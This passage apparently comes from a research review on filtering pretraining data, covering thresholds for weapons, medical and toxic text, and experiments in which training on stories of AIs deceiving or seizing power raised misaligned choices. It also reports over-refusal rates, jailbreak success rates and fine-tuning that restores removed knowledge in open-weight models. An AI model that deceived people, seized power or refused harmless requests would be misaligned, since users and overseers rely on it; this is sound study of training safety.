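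Chen and colleagues chose their threshold, 0.939, from training results. They plotted the weapons score against each harmless score at several thresholds and picked a point where the weapons score had fallen by a third and the harmless scores had not fallen significantly. This method measures what the developer cares about, and it works even if the classifier's scores are badly calibrated, because 0.939 only identifies one setting of the filter.

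However, developers can usually afford several training runs only with small models, and a larger model may learn the same material from fewer documents. A noisy test can also miss real damage, so "no significant drop" is a weak guarantee. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results will sometimes pick one that did well by chance. Training a second pair of models at the chosen threshold would guard against that.

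Developers who choose a threshold by training results still have to decide how many points on ordinary chemistry and biology they would give up to lower the weapons score by one point. Anthropic hardly faced this decision, because scores on harmless subjects barely moved at the threshold it chose. A lower threshold might therefore have been better, unless those scores begin to fall at thresholds just below that one.

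### What filtered models can still do

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but a user can supply more information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

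This affects how much harm each kind of filtering error does. If an attacker can easily find the missing document and paste it in, removing it from training prevents less harm, so the threshold should be higher. But removing a harmless paper also does less harm if legitimate users can supply it when they need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give trusted users access to a database of the removed material. The company could then set a lower threshold. The developer of an open-weight model can't control who supplies which documents.

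Anyone can also train an open-weight model further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with about 300 million tokens of biology papers, and their filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. They had more than 24,000 expert-selected papers, a collection they argue most attackers would struggle to assemble.

Researchers now dispute how much slow relearning proves. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that how fast these same models relearn depends partly on technical features unrelated to which documents a filter removed, though they accept that filtering can still be useful. The dispute concerns what happens after someone alters the model, so it doesn't affect the scores of the models as released.

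O'Brien (2026), first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has also become more pessimistic. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he writes that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". In 2025 he thought that a model able to use dangerous documents only when someone supplied them would add little, because an attacker who had the documents could read them. By autumn 2026 AI agents were running his own experiments around the clock, and he no longer found that argument convincing. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

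If he is right, the best threshold for one generation of models may be wrong for the next. A model that can work out a missing step from general chemistry gains little from a document that spells it out. Removing that document then does less good, while mistakenly removing harmless chemistry does as much harm as before. Lowering the threshold further would help only if the filter removed so much chemistry that the model could no longer work out the step, which would also make the model poor at chemistry in general.

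### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing dangerous material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes it as an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of those that O'Brien and colleagues trained. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

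The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. O'Brien calls the results pretty weak and points out that headlines about Moonshot curbing the model's hacking ability don't show how small the effect was. An attacker choosing between the two models would still be much better off with the new one.

Moonshot may not have filtered a pretraining corpus at all. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes). If Moonshot removed material only from that later stage, the model would have kept whatever its base had already learned about hacking from the web.

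Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. Much of it is ordinary programming skill applied to a different end, and a model can acquire that skill by practising on harmless software. Filtering documents can't remove a skill learned this way, whatever the threshold. In WMDP-Bio, by contrast, many questions depend on a specific finding or laboratory method that a model is unlikely to know unless it appeared in the training data.

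## Medical text: removing words instead of documents, and what over-removal costs

The weapons filters delete a whole document, including any harmless text in it, when its score is too high. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried removing only the words on the target topic. Their models were too small to show real weapons knowledge, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, the nearest subject.

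They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so at least 59% contained some and stayed in the corpus. A model can learn from small amounts of text like this. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

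### Finding and removing medical tokens

A language model trains by predicting each token from the ones before it and adjusting its parameters slightly after each error. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of interrupting this process for medical tokens. *Loss masking* keeps the medical tokens in the text but skips the adjustments for errors in predicting them. The model may still learn something about medical words from seeing them as context. *Removal* also skips these adjustments, but it replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the medical words but the text has gaps.

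No large corpus has every medical word marked, so the researchers labelled one using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activity inside a language model into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single topic. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

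Running this on the full corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Its F1 was 0.89 on web pages, against 0.81 for a larger general-purpose model. Most of the improvement came from combining two small models, one that processes text forwards and one backwards. A developer may not need token-level labels, since token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents made only slightly worse filters.

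### The threshold sweep and the effect of model size

Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered by either the token classifier or the document classifier, at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then measured each model's loss (its prediction error) on medical and biological text. When both methods raised loss on medical text by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised loss on biological text less.

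They then kept each classifier at one threshold and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute to match token removal and about 1/30 to match document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

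The gap between 7,000 and 30 overstates the practical difference. The two filters were not set to do equal damage to other knowledge, and the token filters slightly lowered scores in biology. On two medical exams, all the filtered models scored near chance. The difference was clearer in written answers. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food, the document-filtered model gave a muddled answer about food poisoning, and the loss-masked model attributed it to bullying and social media.

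In an independent comparison, Glarou and Jaggi used each method to remove 20% of tokens from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. Token filtering raised the loss on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, and the loss on biology questions 2.3 times as much. On these figures, token filtering looks stronger but not more precise. It may still be more precise, because a document filter strict enough to raise the medical loss by the same amount might raise the biology loss more than token filtering did.

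The removed knowledge is easier to restore than a 7,000-fold slowdown might suggest. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) point out that Rathi and Radford's filtered models caught up with the unfiltered ones after further training on medical text, using less than 0.2% of the original number of tokens, and that larger models needed a smaller share. Marosi and Antal found a similar pattern in models of chess, molecules and web text. As a model improves on everything else, it falls further behind on the withheld skill but needs less data to learn it later. They conclude that filtering delays a capability.

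### What the default threshold implies

For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold that maximised F1 on held-out pages from the same corpus. The token classifier's best F1 was 0.894, which implies a threshold of about 0.45 on a calibrated score. As with their document classifier, that threshold treats a miss as only slightly worse than a false positive (1.2 times as bad). Maximising F1 was a reasonable way to compare filtering methods, which was their purpose, but it would be a poor way to set a threshold for weapons material.

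Another of their experiments suggests that misses deserve more weight. They randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained models on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one decision in twenty raises that to about 15%. The first extra errors made filtering much less effective, while later ones did less additional damage. This resembles the dose-response curve that rises fast and then flattens, where most of the benefit comes from removing the last of the harmful data.

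Marosi and Antal's chess experiments suggest why the curve might have that shape. They used loss masking to withhold a random share of the examples of replying to check, then measured the odds that the model gave to a legal reply over one that left the king in danger. Let $f$ be the share of examples kept. For models that have made equal progress on the rest of the data,

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \times \text{odds}(1) + (1-f) \times \text{odds}(0)$$

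where $\text{odds}(1)$ belongs to a model trained with all the examples and $\text{odds}(0)$ to one trained with none. Suppose these are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1.

| Examples kept | Odds of a legal reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 20% | 20.6 to 1 | 95% |
| 5% | 5.9 to 1 | 86% |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Withholding the first 80% of the examples lowers the model's score by about four points, while withholding the last 5% lowers it by about 36. The formula closely fitted the results for chess and for a 7-billion-parameter model naming countries' capitals. For other skills it was accurate only after Marosi and Antal adjusted it to the data, so it may not hold for weapons knowledge. The documents a filter misses also aren't a random sample, so they may teach the model more or less than the ones the filter catches.

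### Lowering the threshold of a weak classifier

A developer who can't build a better classifier can lower the threshold of the one they have. Rathi and Radford argue that this works if the model being trained is large enough. A very low threshold removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the other text, but a large model can still learn the other subjects from what remains.

The experiments used loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters. Removing more tokens brought the larger models closer to the ideal of poor medical and good general performance. But stricter filters also made models worse at everything, including the subjects the developer wanted to keep.

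However, they lowered the threshold of their best classifier, so their conclusion about weak classifiers is an inference. A weak classifier has a worse ROC curve, so it would delete more harmless text for every medical token it caught than theirs did. Nobody has measured how large a model would have to be to make up for that extra loss.

The filter also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective.

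### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows no medicine may still give bad answers to medical questions. A developer would want it to refuse these questions, but it might need some medical knowledge to recognise them. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests hardly any more often. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It did better when the researchers trained it to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the form of the training may partly explain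 its failure.

Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models only had to distinguish words they had been trained to predict from words they had not. That distinction would not help with toxic text, which mostly uses familiar words. It also gives developers only coarse control over what a model refuses. Small token-filtered models were noticeably worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who filtered out both might struggle to make a model refuse one topic but discuss the other.

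### When deleting text becomes expensive

How much a developer loses from a false positive depends on how much text and compute they have. A developer with more text than they can use loses little by deleting some, but one who has to train on the same text several times loses material that could have taught the model something new.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto studied the second situation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and compared training on all of it with training on what each of five quality filters kept. Quality filters select text to keep, but the table gives the share each one removed.

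| Quality filter | Share of tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Pages with too few common English words | 49.6% |
| Pages with too much repetition | 54.7% |
| Pages not in English | 71.8% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 87% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 97.9% |

Unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually overtook the text from all five filters, and it did so sooner for larger models. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking the text from four of the filters. Deliberately added junk did little lasting harm to large models. Adding documents with their words in random order improved a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, unless the junk outnumbered the real text by eight to one.

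The larger the corpus, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to beat filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670 million tokens before the unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Extrapolating across a 24,000-fold increase in text, to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so quality filters probably help on a corpus of that size for now.

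*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), by contrast, seems to support strict filtering. For German, where text is scarcer than in English, training repeatedly on small, strictly filtered sets worked better than training once on larger, less filtered ones. But the single pass may have put the larger sets at a disadvantage, because Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text often needs several passes before it outperforms filtered text.

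Mohri and colleagues measured loss on general text and scores on easy benchmarks but did not test any safety targets, so their results don't show whether the unfiltered models had learned anything dangerous. Their filters also removed half of the text or more, while O'Brien and colleagues' main filter removed about 5% of the annealing documents. Removing 5% may do a model very little harm, unless that 5% includes most of the text on one subject.

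Their results suggest that a developer shouldn't keep the same threshold forever. There is reason to raise it as compute outgrows the supply of text, because each harmless document becomes more valuable. But a model that can learn from scrambled pages can probably also learn more from the few harmful documents that a filter misses, which is a reason to lower the threshold. None of the experiments here shows which effect grows faster.

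A developer filtering for quality can label poor text instead of deleting it. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents and put the rating at the start of each one. Labelling only the mathematics and code this way raised a 7.5-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 43.1 to 48.7. However, labelling wouldn't keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, because the model would still train on the text.

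### Confining flagged knowledge to removable parameters

Another method trains on the flagged text but controls where the model stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved about 3% of the units in each layer of a model for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier confidently flags can change only the reserved parameters. Text that it confidently labels harmless trains the rest of the model with the reserved parameters switched off. All other text trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

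The advantage of this method is that it still works when the classifier misses some of the unwanted text. Once the reserved parameters specialise in the unwanted subject, unflagged text on that subject mostly changes those parameters too, so deleting them also removes most of what the model learned from that text.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unflagged. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts *leakage*, and here it was 0.7%. For their largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when they left up to 40% of the Spanish unflagged. It was higher in smaller models. With an ordinary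 filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from every missed document as it would from any other.

Low leakage would raise the threshold considerably. Suppose a developer considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false positive and so removes anything with a calibrated score above 0.01. If leakage were 2%, a miss would do only a fiftieth of the damage, making it about twice as bad as a false positive. The threshold would then rise to 0.34, which would spare a lot of harmless text.

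That calculation is probably too optimistic. The unflagged Spanish stories were a random sample, so they closely resembled the flagged ones. A real classifier tends to miss unusual documents, and what a model learns from those may not end up in the reserved parameters. In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the site. Their model was as good at biology as an ordinary one trained with 1% of the compute, compared with 4% to 5% for two document filters. That is an improvement, but much smaller than we would expect from the leakage figures. The method also reduced general knowledge by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would.

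*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, which uses removable modules, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With every document labelled, the method removed unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. With only half of the data labelled, a filtered 800-million-parameter model was as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. Removable modules lowered that figure to 60%, though a model at that stage has still learned a lot about those subjects.

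Removable modules also make false positives less permanent. A company that runs its own model can leave the virology module on for trusted researchers, who then still benefit from any harmless biology the classifier wrongly flagged. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete the module before release, and everyone would lose that benefit. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the masking method to mixture-of-experts models, which Shilov and colleagues did not test. These models send each token through only some of their parameters.

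Glarou and Jaggi remove flagged text and also regularly interrupt training with a step that makes the model worse at predicting a sample of it. At a billion parameters, this multiplied the further training needed to restore medical performance by 20, though the total was still only about 2 million tokens. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of the corpus but trained the model against only the highest-scoring 5%. The stricter threshold makes sense because a harmless document flagged by mistake does more damage when the model trains against it than when the filter deletes it.

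## Toxic and harmful web text: a classifier audit and the effects on model behaviour

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of web corpora before training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) audited a classifier made for this purpose and found that most documents it rated "severe" were harmless. Several other experiments suggest that even an accurate filter for toxic text may not make a model behave better.

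### What the classifier flagged

The classifier, SafeLM, comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which released it as a general tool for filtering web text. It scores each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) for harms such as harassment, fraud and malware. Minder's team ran it over a large web corpus and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful, which flagged 4.7% of documents. They then had a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore samples of the flagged documents.

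| SafeLM score | Share of all documents | Share of the sample that Opus scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 77.4% | not checked |
| 1 (minimal) | 9.7% | not checked |
| 2 (mild) | 8.2% | not checked |
| 3 (moderate) | 2.7% | 85% |
| 4 (significant) | 1.0% | 98% |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% | 97% |

Of the 975 documents that SafeLM had scored 5, Opus confirmed only 2.7% and rated 61% benign (0 or 1). Typical false positives were domain registration records, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets for industrial chemicals. Of 1,000 documents that SafeLM had scored 3 or 4, Opus rated three as severe.

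These figures give a rough base rate for severe documents. Of the 1.0% of the corpus that scored 5, 2.7% was severe, which is 0.027% of the corpus. Of the 3.7% that scored 3 or 4, 0.3% was severe, which adds 0.011%. The total is about 0.038%, or one document in 2,600. A filter that deleted everything scored 3 or more would remove about 124 documents for each severe one it caught.

The estimate assumes that Opus's scores are right. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "severe", because SafeLM was trained on labels from GPT-4o-mini, but a domain registration record is harmless by any definition. The estimate also assumes that the samples are typical, and the second sample contained only three severe documents. Because of chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 per 1,000, which would mean between 80 and 150 removals for each severe document.

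Only an estimated three in 1,000 documents scoring 3 or 4 are severe, but there are nearly four times as many of them as documents scoring 5, so they include almost 30% of the estimated severe documents. A filter with its threshold at 5 would remove 37 documents for each severe one. Lowering the threshold to 3 would remove another 333 for each additional severe one. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if keeping a severe document is more than about 330 times as bad as losing one that isn't severe.

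That calculation counts all text short of severe as harmless, which is too strict. Opus gave a score of 3 or more to 15% of the documents that SafeLM had scored 3, so at least a tenth of all the flagged documents were harmful by the project's own definition. The filter's precision is therefore below 1% if its target is severe text, and about 10% or more if its target is text that is at least moderately harmful.

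Much of the low precision is deliberate. Maini and colleagues wanted to catch as much unsafe text as possible, and when they trained their larger classifiers, including the type Minder and colleagues used, they weighted errors on unsafe examples 100 times as heavily as errors on safe ones. In a two-class classifier, this has the same effect as a cost ratio of 100, because a document with a 1% chance of being unsafe would get a raw score of about 0.5. A developer who downloads such a classifier also adopts its makers' cost ratio, whatever threshold the developer chooses.

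### Verification bias

The audit can't measure recall, because Opus checked only documents that SafeLM had flagged. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If doctors biopsy only the patients who test positive, they learn how many positives were false but not how many cancers the test missed.

The 95.3% of documents that scored below 3 could contain very few severe ones or a great many. This group is so large that even if only a tiny share were severe, that would be many documents.

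| Severe documents among those not flagged (assumed) | Resulting recall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 29% |

All three rows are consistent with the audit. In the bottom row, severe documents would make up 0.13% of the corpus, more than three times the 0.04% estimated above. The 0.04% figure is therefore the share of documents that are both severe and flagged.

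Minder and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that SafeLM rarely underestimated severity within the flagged set. This shows only that few of the documents scored 3 or 4 deserved a 5, not that recall was high.

To estimate recall, someone would have to check documents that the classifier did not flag. If a random sample of 30,000 contained no severe documents, the share of severe documents among all the unflagged ones would very probably be below 1 in 10,000, which would put recall for severe text at 80% or more. That is too much reading for a person, but a language model could do it. A plan that required less reading would sample heavily from the documents scored 1 or 2, where most of the misses probably are, and more lightly from those scored 0.

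### Why a low threshold suited this project

Minder and colleagues inserted a comment into each flagged document rather than deleting it. The comments were written in the voice of the assistant they wanted the model to become, and averaged 53 tokens. They responded to the text above them and cited articles from a written list of values, which the researchers call a constitution. The researchers wanted the model to learn about the world from the documents and the assistant's values from the comments.

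The researchers wanted to avoid false negatives, which in this scheme leave a harmful page with no comment. A false positive only adds an unnecessary comment to a harmless page. They deliberately annotated a random sample of benign documents, containing as many tokens as the harmful ones, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful text. In a smaller experiment, models did worse when only the harmful documents had comments, so false positives may have done this project no harm.

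Even if each unnecessary comment does some harm, the threshold for adding a comment should be far lower than for deletion. Suppose that missing a severe document is 20 times as bad as losing a harmless one. The threshold for deletion is then 1/21, or 4.8%. The annotated documents averaged about 1,000 tokens, and a comment adds about 5% to the length. If an unnecessary comment is therefore a twentieth as bad as losing a harmless document, missing a severe document is 400 times as bad as adding an unnecessary comment, and the threshold falls to 0.25%. About 0.3% of the documents that SafeLM scored 3 or 4 were severe, which is slightly above the threshold for annotation and far below the one for deletion.

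### Filtered, annotated and untreated models

Minder and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on untreated text. Another, called "Filtered", was not trained to predict documents scored 3 or more, though those documents stayed in the training data. Rathi and Radford tried the same kind of loss masking on medical words. Other models trained on annotated text, either throughout or only near the end. All the models then received the same conversational training.

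The models annotated from the start did best on questions about the constitution. One of them answered 66.7% correctly, compared with 55.2% for the untreated model. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the same model chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the untreated one. Filtering brought no such improvement. All the annotated models also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than the filtered and untreated models did.

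In a smaller version of the experiment, using models with 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered data scored 30% on the constitution questions. The model trained on untreated data scored 26%, and the one trained with annotations from the start scored 37%. Guessing would score 25%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the filter may have had no effect.

This comparison favours annotation because the researchers wrote the conversation data in the same voice as the comments, and the advantage on moral dilemmas appeared only when the two voices matched. It is also a weak test of filtering, because most of what the filter removed was harmless and nobody knows how much harmful text it missed.

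One variation suggests that the harmful documents themselves were useful. When the researchers kept the comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them, its score on the constitution questions fell close to the untreated model's score. The experiment used only one small model, but the result fits with several other experiments on toxic text.

### Adding toxic forum posts on purpose

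Developers remove toxic text so that the model will produce less of it, but this may also make the model worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, cite a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

Li and colleagues also studied what happens after a developer tries to make the model less toxic. They trained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from the anonymous forum 4chan. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points while keeping the amount of C4 text the same. They trained each version twice.

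More forum text made the models more toxic when nobody intervened. It also made them steadily better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones, and a moderate amount slightly improved their general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to reduce toxicity by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text as the model generates text. With strong steering, toxicity fell as the share of forum text in the training data rose, then climbed again at the highest shares. Models trained on some forum text were less toxic than the model trained on none.

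Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the *entanglement* of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept,

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that a direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity has high entanglement, steering away from it also disturbs unrelated concepts.

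To test this, they trained a tiny model that had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, but it became much less entangled as they added examples of it. In the larger models, they tested how well a simple classifier could detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, one of the small units that a language model uses to relate words to each other. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% forum text, but classifiers on more of its heads were very accurate. This matters because the steering method acts on only the 30 best heads.

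The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary web filter harms a model. It starts from an already cleaned corpus and adds toxic text up to a level that the researchers call exaggerated. A developer choosing a threshold needs to know what happens between the natural level of toxic text and zero, and the experiment's first step of five percentage points is probably larger than that whole range. The benefit of adding toxic text also depends on steering the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained only on the clean text.

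### Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues tested filtering at the lowest possible threshold by training a model only on documents scored 0. They then added rewritten versions of what they had removed. They rewrote documents scored 1 to 3 as explanations that put the subject in context. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned documents scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into articles on why such requests are wrong.

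The models had 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Training data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone seems to have made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. Average scores on general tests barely changed, from 42.8% to 42.7%, so the filtered model was not simply less capable.

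All the models had later training that included refusals, after which almost no attacks succeeded on any of them. The researchers then trained them further on school mathematics, which weakened the refusals, and measured the figures above. The figures therefore measure how well each model's safety training survived the mathematics training. A rise of five points between two models could partly be chance.

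Keeping only documents scored 0 is also an extreme filter. In the corpus that Minder and colleagues scored, the same rule would have removed 22.6% of documents, including everything rated minimal or mild. The result is a reason to avoid a very low threshold for toxic text, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer deleted only documents scored 4 or 5.

Maini and colleagues also tried marking unsafe passages with a warning symbol during pretraining. When the trained model generated text, a search procedure discarded the half of possible continuations most likely to lead to that symbol. Together with the rewritten data, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 8.4%. When they introduced the symbol only in later training, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

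A model can also resist attacks by refusing too many requests. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and report no increase in refusals, although they acknowledge a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction. Minder and colleagues used different tests and found that the released SafeLM model refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own small models. When they replaced SafeLM's conversation training with their own, the rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. The conversation training, rather than the pretraining data, therefore caused most of the excess refusals and some of the model's apparent safety.

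### Injecting each kind of error separately

None of these experiments separates the effect of missing harmful text from the effect of flagging harmless text. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by adding known errors to the labels. That study concerns fine-tuning, not pretraining, and it used the labels to choose the prompt for each example without deleting any examples.

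Most of their training examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as financial advice that used the right technical terms but would harm the client. Deleting these would have left too few examples to teach the wanted trait, so the researchers used *inoculation prompting*, which puts an explicit request for the unwanted trait before each of these examples during training. The model learns to show the trait when asked, and users normally don't ask for it. A small set of clean examples, which showed only the wanted trait, had ordinary prompts.

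A false negative here is a bad example that the researchers treated as clean and paired with an ordinary prompt in training. A false positive is a clean example that they paired with a request for bad behaviour. The table shows the average strength of the unwanted trait when nobody asked for it, on a scale from 0 to 100, across six pairs of traits with three training runs each.

| Error rate | False negatives only | False positives only | Both |
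|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 | 52.1 |

The two percentages are of groups of different sizes, so the contrast is even greater than it looks. A 5% false negative rate changed about 60 of the 5,000 training positions and raised the score by 7 points, while a 50% false positive rate changed nearly 1,900 positions and lowered the score by 2 points.

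The first false negatives also raised the score the most, so the dose-response curve rises fast and then flattens. Each percentage point of error added about 1.5 points to the score between 0% and 5% error, but about 0.6 between 25% and 50%.

False positives may do more harm when a filter deletes flagged examples than they did in this study, where a wrongly flagged example stayed in the training data and still taught the wanted trait. For comparison, the researchers trained models on only the small clean set, as if a filter had deleted everything else. These models kept 56% of the wanted trait, while models trained with the full method kept 97%. Both showed about the same amount of the unwanted trait. Repeating the clean examples about 20 times raised retention of the wanted trait from 56% to 91% and further reduced the unwanted trait, but nearly half of the responses in the financial advice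 experiment were then unusable.

The errors were also random. Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that a real classifier makes systematic mistakes, such as missing subtle cases, and those might do more or less harm than random ones.

### Text about AI systems that misbehave

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. A model trained on it might learn that AIs behave this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, using that project's unfiltered model as the baseline.

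Their blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which amounted to 9.3% of the pretraining data. They also trained two models on unfiltered data plus about 1% of extra documents, written by language models, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's extra documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a similar situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action, so a model choosing at random would be misaligned half the time. The extra documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but none of the situations in the questions drawn from textbooks.

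| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

Here filtering improved behaviour, but adding good examples improved it much more. A model with both treatments did about as well as one with only the good examples. Maini and colleagues added their refusals and moral education to an already filtered corpus, so their experiment can't show whether filtering still helped after those additions.

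The figures in the table are for models before any conversation training. After that training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxic text. The effect depends on timing, because some models that received such documents only near the end of pretraining remained more misaligned.

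These results come from one training run per model and from questions with two possible answers, a test very different from observing an AI agent do real work. The good examples also closely resembled the test, and stories that only showed an AI as a kind and reliable companion helped much less.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering biology text made models worse at answering questions about biological weapons, as their developers hoped, but filtering toxic text has sometimes made models harder to keep safe. Tice and colleagues suggest that these results differ because filtering can leave a model ignorant of a technical subject, while good behaviour may depend on having seen bad behaviour and a reason to reject it.

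Filtering affects knowledge, such as a laboratory method, differently from a tendency, such as insulting people. If no document in the corpus describes the method and the model can't work it out, the model can't explain it. Insulting people takes only ordinary words and some idea of what hurts, and a model can learn both from harmless text. Deleting every insult therefore doesn't remove the ability, but it does remove examples that would help the model recognise insults and learn to avoid them.

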